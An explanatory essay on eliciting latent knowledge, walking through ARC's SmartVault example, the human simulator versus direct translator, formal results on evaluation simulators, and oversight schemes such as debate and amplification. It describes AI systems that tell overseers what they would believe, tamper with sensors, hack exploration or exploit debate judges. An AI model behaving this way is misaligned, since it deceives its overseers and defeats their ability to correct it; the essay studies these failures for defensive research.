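# Human simulators, direct translators and the case for stronger overseers

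## Supervision as pointing, and the two concepts it may pick out

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The name and the standard statement of the problem come from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. Latent knowledge here means whatever a model has worked out and uses in its predictions, whether or not it states it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that these facts are latent for the person asking, though the model may observe them directly.

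A capable model may already have the concept of truth, in which case training only has to pick it out. But the model also has a concept of what people would believe, and the labels people write fit both, so training may pick out the wrong one.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false, but the model could still learn to separate the two because doing so helps with prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen.

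Their premise is that falsehoods keep company. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In 2,913 annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article both carried a "certainly false" label about twice as often as chance would predict. (The label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so it is only a rough stand-in for false claims.) Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which every text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that infers which kind of text it is processing can predict the second attribute better. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the saving equals the binary entropy of ρ:

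H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

That saving is one bit when half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the setting of the main experiments. This was still enough for a one-layer network to develop a linear boundary between correct and incorrect texts in its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The boundary appeared at around 7,500 batches of training data, long after the network had memorised the facts, which it did within about 1,000 batches.

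Something similar holds in a real model, Meta's pretrained Llama-3-8B. In its middle and late layers, a linear classifier separated true statements about which languages people speak from altered ones with over 95% accuracy. The model's predictions also depended on this distinction. When two false sentences came first instead of two true ones, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the activations toward the "true" side tended to raise it again.

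In this work, however, "truth" means whatever attribute the training data most often pairs with a subject, so a popular misconception would fall on the true side of the boundary. The result shows that a model can learn a true/false distinction without labels, but not that the distinction matches the facts where most writers have them wrong.

Concept pointing is the view that training selects a concept the model already has instead of teaching it a new one. On this view, training needs only enough examples to single out the concept from others in the model, which is fewer than it would need to build the concept. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, argues that a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model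 already knows". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting evidence from earlier work, including a finding that a model's internal states can predict whether a claim it generates is true even when the text is misleading.

In a December 2023 post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike considered how to get true answers to difficult questions that nobody can answer. Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman models, proposed training the model to "generalize the concept 'truth' from a set of other questions that humans can answer".

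### What people would believe

Pretraining text also includes many people with false beliefs. To predict what a character in a story will say or do next, a model has to keep track of what that character has and has not seen.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the mechanism behind this in three models with 14 to 405 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters, Bob and Carla, each fill an opaque container with a drink. The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container, unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla. When it did, the models formed an internal tag for who can see whom, then used the tag to retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs. When Prakash and colleagues swapped internal states between stories, the models' answers changed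 as expected if they work this way. The 80 stories studied were ones the model already answered correctly, so the work explains how models succeed at the task but not how often. An earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), found that a linear classifier can detect from a model's activations whether a given agent in a story believes a claim.

Bob is a character in a story, not a person grading the model's answers, but to predict a human label, a model must likewise infer what someone would conclude from what they could see. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth. A concept is more salient if training, or a probe of the model's activations, picks it up more readily.

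### Why people will be weak supervisors

The overseer supplies the labels, and can be a person, a person with AI help, a smaller model or an automatic checker. Supervision is weak when the overseer is less able than the model being trained.

A model can surpass its overseer by observing more or by drawing conclusions that the overseer can't. Friedl and colleagues illustrate these two cases with a telescope and a drone. Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody observed it as a planet until Johann Galle had the right telescope in 1846. An AI system with better instruments than its overseer is in Galle's position. The harder case is a drone that streams its laser distance measurements to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret it, so more data would not help.

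Burns and colleagues expected the problem to arise with code. If a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, people cannot reliably tell whether it is safe to run or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes models as already generating vast amounts of code, with millions of unreadable lines as the next step.

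In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and no human could digest it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said it had full confidence in the result. An automatic overseer could take over from people here because a small program can apply the rules that determine whether a proof is correct, but no such program can decide whether a large piece of software does what its owner intended.

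Weak labels do damage when models learn the errors in them. Canavan and colleagues cite models that imitated human mistakes after training on human labels, and others that made false claims people rated highly after training on human feedback.

### The SmartVault

One response is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably. Paul Christiano called this the naive training strategy in a post published a few months before the ARC report, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He hoped that a model trained this way would learn the "intended policy" of honestly reporting what it believes. For example, an AI system that bought a stock for someone because it expected a merger would tell that person about the merger. He worried that the model would instead learn an "instrumental policy", which answers well only as a means of scoring well in training. The simplest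 such policy is to predict how a human would answer. Researchers now use the term easy-to-hard generalization for training a model on questions people can answer reliably and relying on it for questions they cannot.

ARC's report illustrates the worry with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system does it. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next if the system carried out those actions. People judge how good the predicted outcomes look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage the second model scores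 highest.

The owner has to understand only the video, not the actions, which makes the system both useful and dangerous. Some action sequences put a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, so that a thief can leave with the diamond while the camera still shows one. The predicted footage looks perfect, so a sufficiently powerful search will find such sequences and select them over ones that keep the diamond safe but look slightly worse.

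The predictor's internal calculation must contain some trace of the tampering, however, because otherwise it would have predicted footage of an empty pedestal. So the fact the owner needs is somewhere in the system, even though the video doesn't show it.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor questions than rely on them. They think that a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any set of sensors, and that it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to guard the diamond against its own security system.

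The developers add a reporter, the part of the model that answers questions about what the model knows, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation. Training it requires correct answers, which people can't supply for plans they don't understand. The developers therefore let a weak AI control the actuators during the training episodes. Its plans are simple enough to follow on video, and any viewer would notice when it interferes with a sensor, so people can label these episodes with confidence. The developers then hope that the reporter will be just as accurate about plans too subtle for people to follow.

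### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues explore what the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the human's might include a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". Real models are messier, but a training strategy that fails in this simple case can't be said to work regardless of a model's internal structure.

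One possible result of training is a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, then checks which of the human's options covers that spot. Its answers are what the human *should* believe, given what the predictor has computed.

The other is the human simulator. It takes only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a human would believe on seeing the video. The name describes how this reporter computes its answers and doesn't imply a desire for approval. The method ignores most of what the predictor has computed.

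In an easy case, the weak AI closes a door too late, and a thief walks out with the diamond in full view of the camera. The predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in a bag outside the building. The direct translator reads this from the variables and answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator starts from footage of an empty pedestal, reasons as a viewer would, and gives the same answer, which matches the human label.

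Now suppose the strong AI runs the vault. The thief again leaves with the diamond, but this time the plan corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics that no human knows about, so the screen still shows a diamond. The predictor's variables still represent the diamond as being in the bag, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. The human simulator starts from footage of a diamond on a pedestal and a list of actions that would not look suspicious to a person, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

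The tampered vault is a disagreement case, meaning that the truth differs from what the overseer believes, so the two reporters give different answers. They give the same answer in the easy case and in every other case that people label correctly.

A direct translator can still be wrong, because it repeats the predictor's error when a trick fools the predictor as well as the owner. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest answers, which give the value to which the model itself assigns the highest probability. They prove that the two coincide in suitable environments for a sufficiently capable and informed agent. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for what ARC calls a human simulator, because the overseer may be a program or another model, whose verdicts a reporter can learn to predict just as well.

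One approach to the problem, scalable oversight, makes the overseer stronger, usually with AI help, so that its labels stay correct as models improve. Another relies on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker source's labels outperforms that source. Leike wrote in 2023 that either approach could align superhuman models on its own if it worked perfectly, and expected developers to combine them. Leike was reluctant to rely on generalization alone, because developers would have to take a "leap of faith" on questions nobody can check.

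In the SmartVault example, that leap is the assumption that labels from the easy cases will produce the direct translator. If both reporters fit those labels equally well, must developers build overseers strong enough to judge the tampered vault correctly, or can something other than better labels determine which reporter they get?

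## Why labels people can check do not settle which concept is learned

The worry about the SmartVault rests on a four-step argument:

1. A capable model can represent both what is true and what people would believe.
2. Developers train it only on questions that people answer correctly.
3. On those questions the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so they have the same loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce).
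4. Something other than the labels therefore decides which of the two the model learns.

The last step follows from the third, since the loss can't separate two reporters that score the same. But the first three steps are all somewhat idealized.

### Are there really two concepts?

If a model used one concept for both truth and popular belief, training could not pick the wrong one. The experiments described so far found the two concepts separately, using different kinds of text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for both in a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

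They used false statements about the worlds of ten historical figures and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each figure would have believed some of the statements (for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light) and rejected others. All the statements are false, so a concept of truth doesn't help to sort them. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, told the two groups apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction in the model's activations was almost perpendicular to that of a probe for truth, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). The truth probe gave both groups low scores, −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements that the figure would have accepted.

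Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to speak as each character, using 300 example answers for each. It then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time. So a model can give someone else's answers while its own representation of truth stays roughly the same, much as a human simulator would. But after a more intensive form of character training, the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and their truth scores rose by 0.12.

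A truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether it is true. Another model, Claude, wrote the two groups of false statements from different instructions, and one list includes invented historical events, so the 95.2% may partly reflect the kind of claim. Darwin's beliefs also differ from those of a person grading answers today. The post *Two challenges for ELK* raises the more general difficulty of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. In the tampered SmartVault, the predictor may represent the diamond both as stolen and as something a viewer will think is safe. A direct translator has to read the first representation, and it is not obvious what marks it as the model's belief.

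### How exact is the tie?

The second step assumes perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues make this generous assumption deliberately, because they see many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors in the data, whereas the naive strategy could produce the human simulator even with error-free data. They add that a training method that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would also tolerate a small amount of error, but nobody can tell how accurate the labels must be until someone has such a method.

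The third step requires more than agreement in substance, because wording also matters if training rewards a model for reproducing people's answers exactly. "The diamond is gone" and "Someone has taken it" may both be correct, but a reporter that models the labeller can predict which one the labeller will write. The human simulator therefore gets a lower loss than the direct translator when labellers have arbitrary habits of this kind.

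Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving rule, which compares each answer with a generated alternative and penalizes the answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse. An honest answer should rarely lose such a comparison, whatever its wording. But the rule has trouble with forecasts. If a reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stayed, that answer is not unambiguously worse than one of 90%. ARC thinks a different predictor design would deal with this.

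Training on checkable labels could also favour the translator. A simulator has to predict what people will conclude, and a model may be worse at that than at the facts. If the model knows that a piece of code contains a bug but wrongly expects the engineer to miss it, the simulator will report no bug. When the engineer catches the bug, the correct label counts against the simulator. ARC's argument concerns a simulator that makes no such mistakes in training, which would be hard for a real network to achieve.

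### What decides when the labels do not

Networks that fit the same training data can behave very differently on new questions. To study this, Yang and Park (2026, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*) pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Cities appeared as codes without coordinates, so each network had to form its own map.

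Every network then learned to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. The examples therefore did not show what to do when a question mixed the two groups.

The median network correctly answered 89% of new questions of the familiar kind. Accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and networks that failed on them could fit the training task as well as networks that did much better. Pretraining performance was also a weak predictor of accuracy on mixed questions. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that did best on mixed questions, about as many as expected by chance.

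The difference in accuracy came from the networks' internal maps of the cities. In a separate version of the set-up, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90% when Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates, but stayed at 17% when they supplied shuffled ones. They also trained two poor networks to match the internal representation of one of the best, which raised the poor networks' accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training the poor networks to match the good network's outputs left them at about 7%, even though their outputs did become more like the good network's.

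This supports the fourth step, because 278 networks saw the same training examples and something else determined how they generalized. It provides little evidence about which reporter training would produce. These were tiny networks in an artificial world, and the poor ones lacked a good map, whereas a model in ARC's problem has both concepts and may use the wrong one. Still, developers who checked only accuracy on familiar questions would have struggled to pick out the good networks.

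### Why the simulator may have the advantage

In his 2021 post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Paul Christiano gave two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy over the intended one (in ARC's later terms, the human simulator over the direct translator). The first is that people label some answers wrongly. The instrumental policy fits these labels too, while the intended policy is penalised slightly whenever its honest answer contradicts one.

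The other reason is that the model may already contain most of what the instrumental policy needs. A model that predicts the world well also predicts the people in it, including what they write when they label data. The instrumental policy only has to use that part of the model. The intended policy needs rules for translating the model's internal terms into ordinary language, and Christiano suspected that those rules contain a lot of information that can't be compressed. He supposed that both policies share a world model that takes a trillion bits to specify, and that the instrumental policy takes another 1,000 bits and the intended one another 10,000. If training favors simpler solutions, it would then favor the instrumental policy. He made these numbers up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

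ARC's report a few months later no longer used a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people as its main case. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that preventing this reuse might not help, because building a new model of people could still be simpler than translating.

Christiano had described how that could happen in another 2021 post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Suppose a person thinks in terms of possible histories of the world, s, with probabilities P, and knows what video O(s) a camera would record in each. The AI has its own versions, s′, P′ and O′, and a function c converts its histories into the person's. After seeing the video ω, the two reporters answer a question q like this:

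Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The translator works out what happened in the AI's terms and then converts the result with c. The simulator goes straight from the video to what a person would infer, so it needs the person's model of the world, P and O, instead of c. The translator is simpler if c takes less information to specify than P and O. The function c could be long if, for example, the AI describes the world as small moving parts and people describe it as solid objects.

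ARC's report includes a toy example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The AI tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and explain the changing counts by imagining objects that move and collide. A direct translator needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and this description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only people's rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

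The direct translator can also be the simpler reporter. If the predictor's model of the world is small, translating from it may take only a short dictionary, while a simulator still has to include everything people use to reason about the world. So a regularizer that penalizes complexity could favour either reporter. Christiano himself wrote of the argument about c that "the whole argument feels kind of shaky", and recommended working through specific examples to see whether the problem is real.

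### Counting the evidence in bits

A simple calculation shows how much the labels contribute. It treats training as Bayesian updating, which is an idealization. Each reporter is a hypothesis about where the labels come from, and it gains or loses credibility according to how probable it made each label:

log₂(final odds) = log₂(starting odds) + sum over labels of log₂[P(label | simulator) / P(label | translator)]

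The odds here are for the simulator against the translator. Suppose every question is yes-or-no, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01.

The human simulator and the direct translator both assign a probability of 0.99 to each of 10,000 correct labels, so each label contributes log₂(0.99/0.99), or zero, to the log odds between them. Even ten million such labels would leave the odds unchanged. With Christiano's illustrative figures, and a prior that halves for every extra bit, the simulator keeps its initial lead of 9,000 bits.

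Now suppose that 100 of the labels are wrong and the simulator predicts each error. It gave each wrong label a probability of 0.99, while the translator gave it 0.01. Each error therefore favours the simulator by log₂(99), or about 6.6 bits. Together, the errors add about 663 bits, which multiplies the odds in the simulator's favour by nearly 10²⁰⁰. The other 9,900 labels are correct and don't change the odds, so they can't offset the errors.

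Even a strong initial preference for honesty could run out. If training started 9,000 bits in favour of the translator, about 1,360 predictable errors would cancel this out. At an error rate of 1%, that takes around 136,000 labels. Christiano made the general point in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. If developers keep collecting labels, keep making some mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training ends up at the instrumental policy "no matter how good our inductive bias is". (Inductive bias is a training method's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well.)

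Only predictable errors change the odds between the two reporters, though. If a labeller makes a random slip, both reporters assign the wrong label the same probability, 0.01, so the odds don't change.

The calculation also leaves out reporters between the two. Suppose the 100 errors follow a pattern, such as a type of camera fault that labellers always overlook, and a rule for that pattern takes 50 bits to write down. A translator with this rule added would be only 50 bits longer, would match all 100 wrong labels, and could still be honest about everything else. Predictable errors are therefore clear evidence against a pure translator, but weaker evidence that training will end in a full human simulator.

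Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Getting a billion examples without a single error would require an error rate of about one in a billion. They think developers might achieve this with care and paranoia, although treating every label this way could be too expensive and might not be necessary. If a handful of wrong labels tip training toward the simulator, those labels have an unusually large influence on the reporter, and an algorithm may be able to find them so that people can recheck or discard them.

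### The theorems of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl and colleagues state the argument mathematically by representing training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Its nodes stand for facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes that fact when it decides.

In one of their examples, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess about it. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't make the reward depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

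The diagram can also represent a change in circumstances, such as weather reports coming from a hotter country, as a change in the probabilities of some of the facts. An agent is robustly capable if it adopts the highest-reward policy under each such change.

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they don't see what the agent believes. They can reward truth, and Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to show why that might be enough. The referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and the referee accepts their report, the call is honest but not truthful. Suppose the referee is rewarded for each call that an infallible video review shows to be correct. The referee's best strategy is still to report an honest best guess. Correct feedback therefore rewards honesty even when the agent is sometimes mistaken. This argument doesn't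 cover questions on which nobody can give correct feedback.

In their main example, an agent has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. In training, the engineer can tell whether the code is correct. Later the agent sees adversarial code, with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect.

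Lemma 1 applies to any two goals that meet two conditions. They have exactly the same best policies in all the training circumstances, and in some other circumstance every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. If training may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training circumstances, it may produce one that pursues the second goal. The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere. Its behaviour in training is perfect by the standard of the first goal, so training may produce it, but it fails at the first goal in the other circumstance.

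Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The two goals are to give the true answer and to give the evaluator's answer. With perfect feedback, they lead to the same behaviour in training. If training does not favour one equally capable agent over another, it may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, the general version of the human simulator. In the code example, the engineer's labels are all correct, but the agent may have learned to predict the engineer, in which case it would approve the adversarial code because the engineer would.

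By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer always approves code with a particular timing bug. An agent that recognizes the bug gets the reward only if it approves the code too. Mistakes that the agent can't predict don't have this effect, for the same reason that random slips didn't change the odds in the calculation above.

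The proof of Theorem 5.1 shows only that the agent is dishonest on the questions that the evaluator gets wrong in training. An agent that copied the engineer on timing bugs and was honest about all other code would collect every reward, like the translator with an extra rule. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that is both optimal and honest throughout training, but not an optimal agent that is honest about most things.

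### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce a simulator, but gives no probability that it will. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either one. It follows quickly from this definition that developers can't rule out the simulator if training is indifferent. The more substantial part of the proof is that perfect feedback leaves the two goals tied.

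The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour", but gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, also depends on the network's internal parameters, which it changes in small steps from a starting point. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano treats it as tending to find solutions close to that point. Two reporters with identical answers can lie at different distances from it, so gradient descent may consistently find one and not the other. Yang and Park's experiment is consistent with this, since what the networks had formed in pretraining largely determined how they generalized. This tendency could favour the translator or the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

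Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion, that dishonesty is certain, and needs stronger assumptions. The agent must be optimal for the training reward, which real models are not. With finite training, a model may never learn to copy a labeller's error that is rare or hard to predict from what the model sees. Experiments are needed to measure how often models do copy their labellers' errors. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the circumstances and that an answer affects the reward only directly, so it does not cover a system whose answers change the facts that people later judge it on.

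Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. These assumptions remove the problem of finding the function c, which might have made honest answers hard to learn or even define, but the ambiguity about which concept is learned remains.

Developers could try to escape Theorem 5.2 by making training favor honest agents instead of being indifferent. They could also give the engineer better tools. An agent that simulates the better-equipped engineer would give better answers, and fewer pieces of code would fool them both. But the theorem still applies if the engineer gets the answer wrong in any circumstance outside training.

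## The case for building stronger overseers

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only where the overseer would be wrong. A better overseer can correctly label some questions that would have fooled the old one. A reporter that simulates the old overseer gets those questions wrong, so the labels favour the translator over that simulator. This is the main argument for scalable oversight.

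### What a label on a disagreement case is worth

In the earlier calculation, a correct label on an easy question left the odds unchanged, and a predictable error moved them 6.6 bits toward the simulator. Now suppose that someone with better tools examines the tampered SmartVault and correctly labels the diamond as gone. The translator gave that label a probability of 0.99, while the simulator of an unaided person gave it 0.01. The log odds for the simulator change by

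log₂(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −6.6 bits

About 1,360 such labels would cancel the 9,000-bit head start that the simulator has under Christiano's made-up figures.

The labels still favour the translator when the aided person makes some mistakes, as long as the aid corrects more than half of the mistakes an unaided person would make. Suppose 100 questions would fool an unaided person, and the aided person gets 90 right and makes the same mistake as the unaided person on the other ten. The ten errors cancel ten of the correct labels, and the remaining 80 put the translator ahead by about 530 bits.

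Training might instead produce a simulator of the *aided* person. If the ten errors are predictable, that reporter matches all 100 labels and has an advantage of about 66 bits over the translator. But it is much less harmful, because it gets ten of these questions wrong instead of 100. As the overseer improves, it matters less which of the two reporters training produces.

A perfect overseer would remove the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the goal as feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. Such a person would know everything relevant that the model knew, so a model that simulated them would give the same answers as one that directly translated its own knowledge.

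### Checking work instead of producing it

An overseer who is less capable than the model can get closer to that goal only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. The Google DeepMind report compares this to the complexity classes P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve.

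People can judge answers better than they can write them, and developers already rely on this when they train models on people's ratings instead of asking people to write the answers. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained this way. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike uses OpenAI's work on it to estimate that the gap between what the labellers could write and what they could judge was roughly equivalent to two or three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

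Using similar units, Leike estimated that oversight has to work for models with up to four orders of magnitude more effective compute than human-level ones, but called the figure an educated guess with sizeable error bars. Simple weak-to-strong generalization might cover one of the four, and the fact that checking work is easier than producing it might cover another one or two. That would leave one or two for scalable oversight and other techniques.

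Research may also be easier to check than to produce. Leike claimed this about academic research generally, including alignment research, in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike would probably not have come up with weak-to-strong generalization, but soon saw that it was worth pursuing once Collin Burns proposed it.

The comparison with P and NP may be misleading, however. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts about the world that people haven't learned. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has probably learned regularities in the proteins that nature produces rather than solved a computationally intractable problem. Such a system may have no chain of reasoning for anyone to check. The Google DeepMind report also acknowledges that most oversight methods need the AI to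 put its reasons into words, and that some correct judgements may rest on statistical patterns that have no short description.

### Critiques and recursive reward modelling

The simplest way to help an overseer is to have a second model look for flaws. Suppose an AI writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. If the second model points to a few lines and explains what is wrong, a lawyer can quickly decide whether the criticism is right. The lawyer then rates the contract with that flaw in mind, and the rating becomes the training label.

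In the SmartVault, a critic might pick out the few actions that corrupt the camera's memory. The owner would then label the diamond as gone, provided that the critic recognizes the trick, reports it and explains it in terms the owner can verify. The owner must also be able to reject bad criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics have helped people find more bugs in code written by models, but that they sometimes invent problems.

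Recursive reward modelling repeats this kind of help on harder and harder tasks. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, so it can rate far more outputs than people have time for. Developers first use people's ratings to train helpers on tasks that people can judge unaided. For the contract, one helper might check whether the definitions are consistent and another whether the deadlines are feasible. People then use the helpers to rate whole contracts, and developers train a new reward model on those better ratings. Models trained with the new reward model become the helpers for a harder task.

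Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes this general approach as turning an imperfect reward signal R into a better one, R′, then R″, and so on. Each round is meant to remove some of the errors that a capable model could exploit, much as a student could exploit a less intelligent teacher by learning which flawed answers the teacher will mark as correct.

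This works only if someone can find simpler tasks that help with the harder one, and if the helpers are reliable. If people overlook an error while training the first helpers, those helpers may pass it on to the labels in the next round.

### Debate

If a person cannot tell whether a critique is correct, another model can criticize the critique. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a game in which two copies of a model argue over an answer. A person judges the argument, and the copy that convinces the judge gets the reward.

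In a typical version of debate, one debater supports its answer with several smaller claims. Its opponent picks one it thinks is false, and the first debater defends that claim with even smaller ones. They continue until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. If every claim rests on ten others and the debate goes six levels deep, the argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one.

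A false answer should lose because at least one of the claims supporting it must be false or fail to support it. A good enough opponent can trace the fault through narrower and narrower claims until the judge can see it. In the SmartVault, a debate over whether the diamond is safe might narrow to whether a particular voltage changes one bit in the camera's memory. The owner could settle that by testing a single chip, without understanding the rest of the plan.

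In complexity theory, a judge with limited time can use debate between perfect players to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A refinement called cross-examination extends this to a larger class, NEXP. It addresses the problem of a debater who asserts something in one line of argument but would deny it in another. The opponent can question that debater without the debater remembering the current debate, and the judge penalizes any contradiction.

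These results are about ideal players, and real debaters have limited computing power. For debate to work, refuting a lie must be easier than lying successfully. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way this can fail, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones, of which only one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which smaller claim to dispute.

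To deal with this, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a newer form of the game, prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability without having to locate the false one. Buhl and colleagues, most at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), believe this makes obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. The method gives an answer only when the conclusion is stable under small changes in the probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol, with worst-case guarantees for a stronger standard under which a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

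To show that a model is safe, Buhl and colleagues need both a sound game and evidence that training teaches the model to play it well. A model could stop training from working by exploration hacking, in which it avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards so that training can't reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and Buhl and colleagues don't think their argument can currently establish that a real system is safe.

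The last assumption is that people judge the final claims well enough. The UK AISI Alignment Team's May 2025 research agenda treats systematic human error as an open problem, because a debater could steer the argument toward questions that people reliably get wrong. Judges can also go wrong when all the evidence is true. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater's framing can influence how a judge interprets truthful evidence.

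### Task decomposition

Amplification starts with a person and a model working together. Ansh Radhakrishnan calls this system Amp(H, W) in a December 2023 post. The human H divides a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model W answer them, and H combines the answers. A stronger model, S, then learns to imitate the whole system. In iterated amplification, S replaces W and the process repeats with harder questions.

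To answer whether the diamond is safe, the owner might have separate copies of W work out what each group of actions does to the doors, the lights and the camera. If one copy reports that the camera's memory no longer matches what its sensor recorded, the owner can conclude that the footage is worthless without having to understand the complete plan.

This assumes that hard questions divide into parts that W can answer and that the person can combine the answers correctly. The tampering might go unnoticed if it depended on an interaction between the door and the camera that no single part covered.

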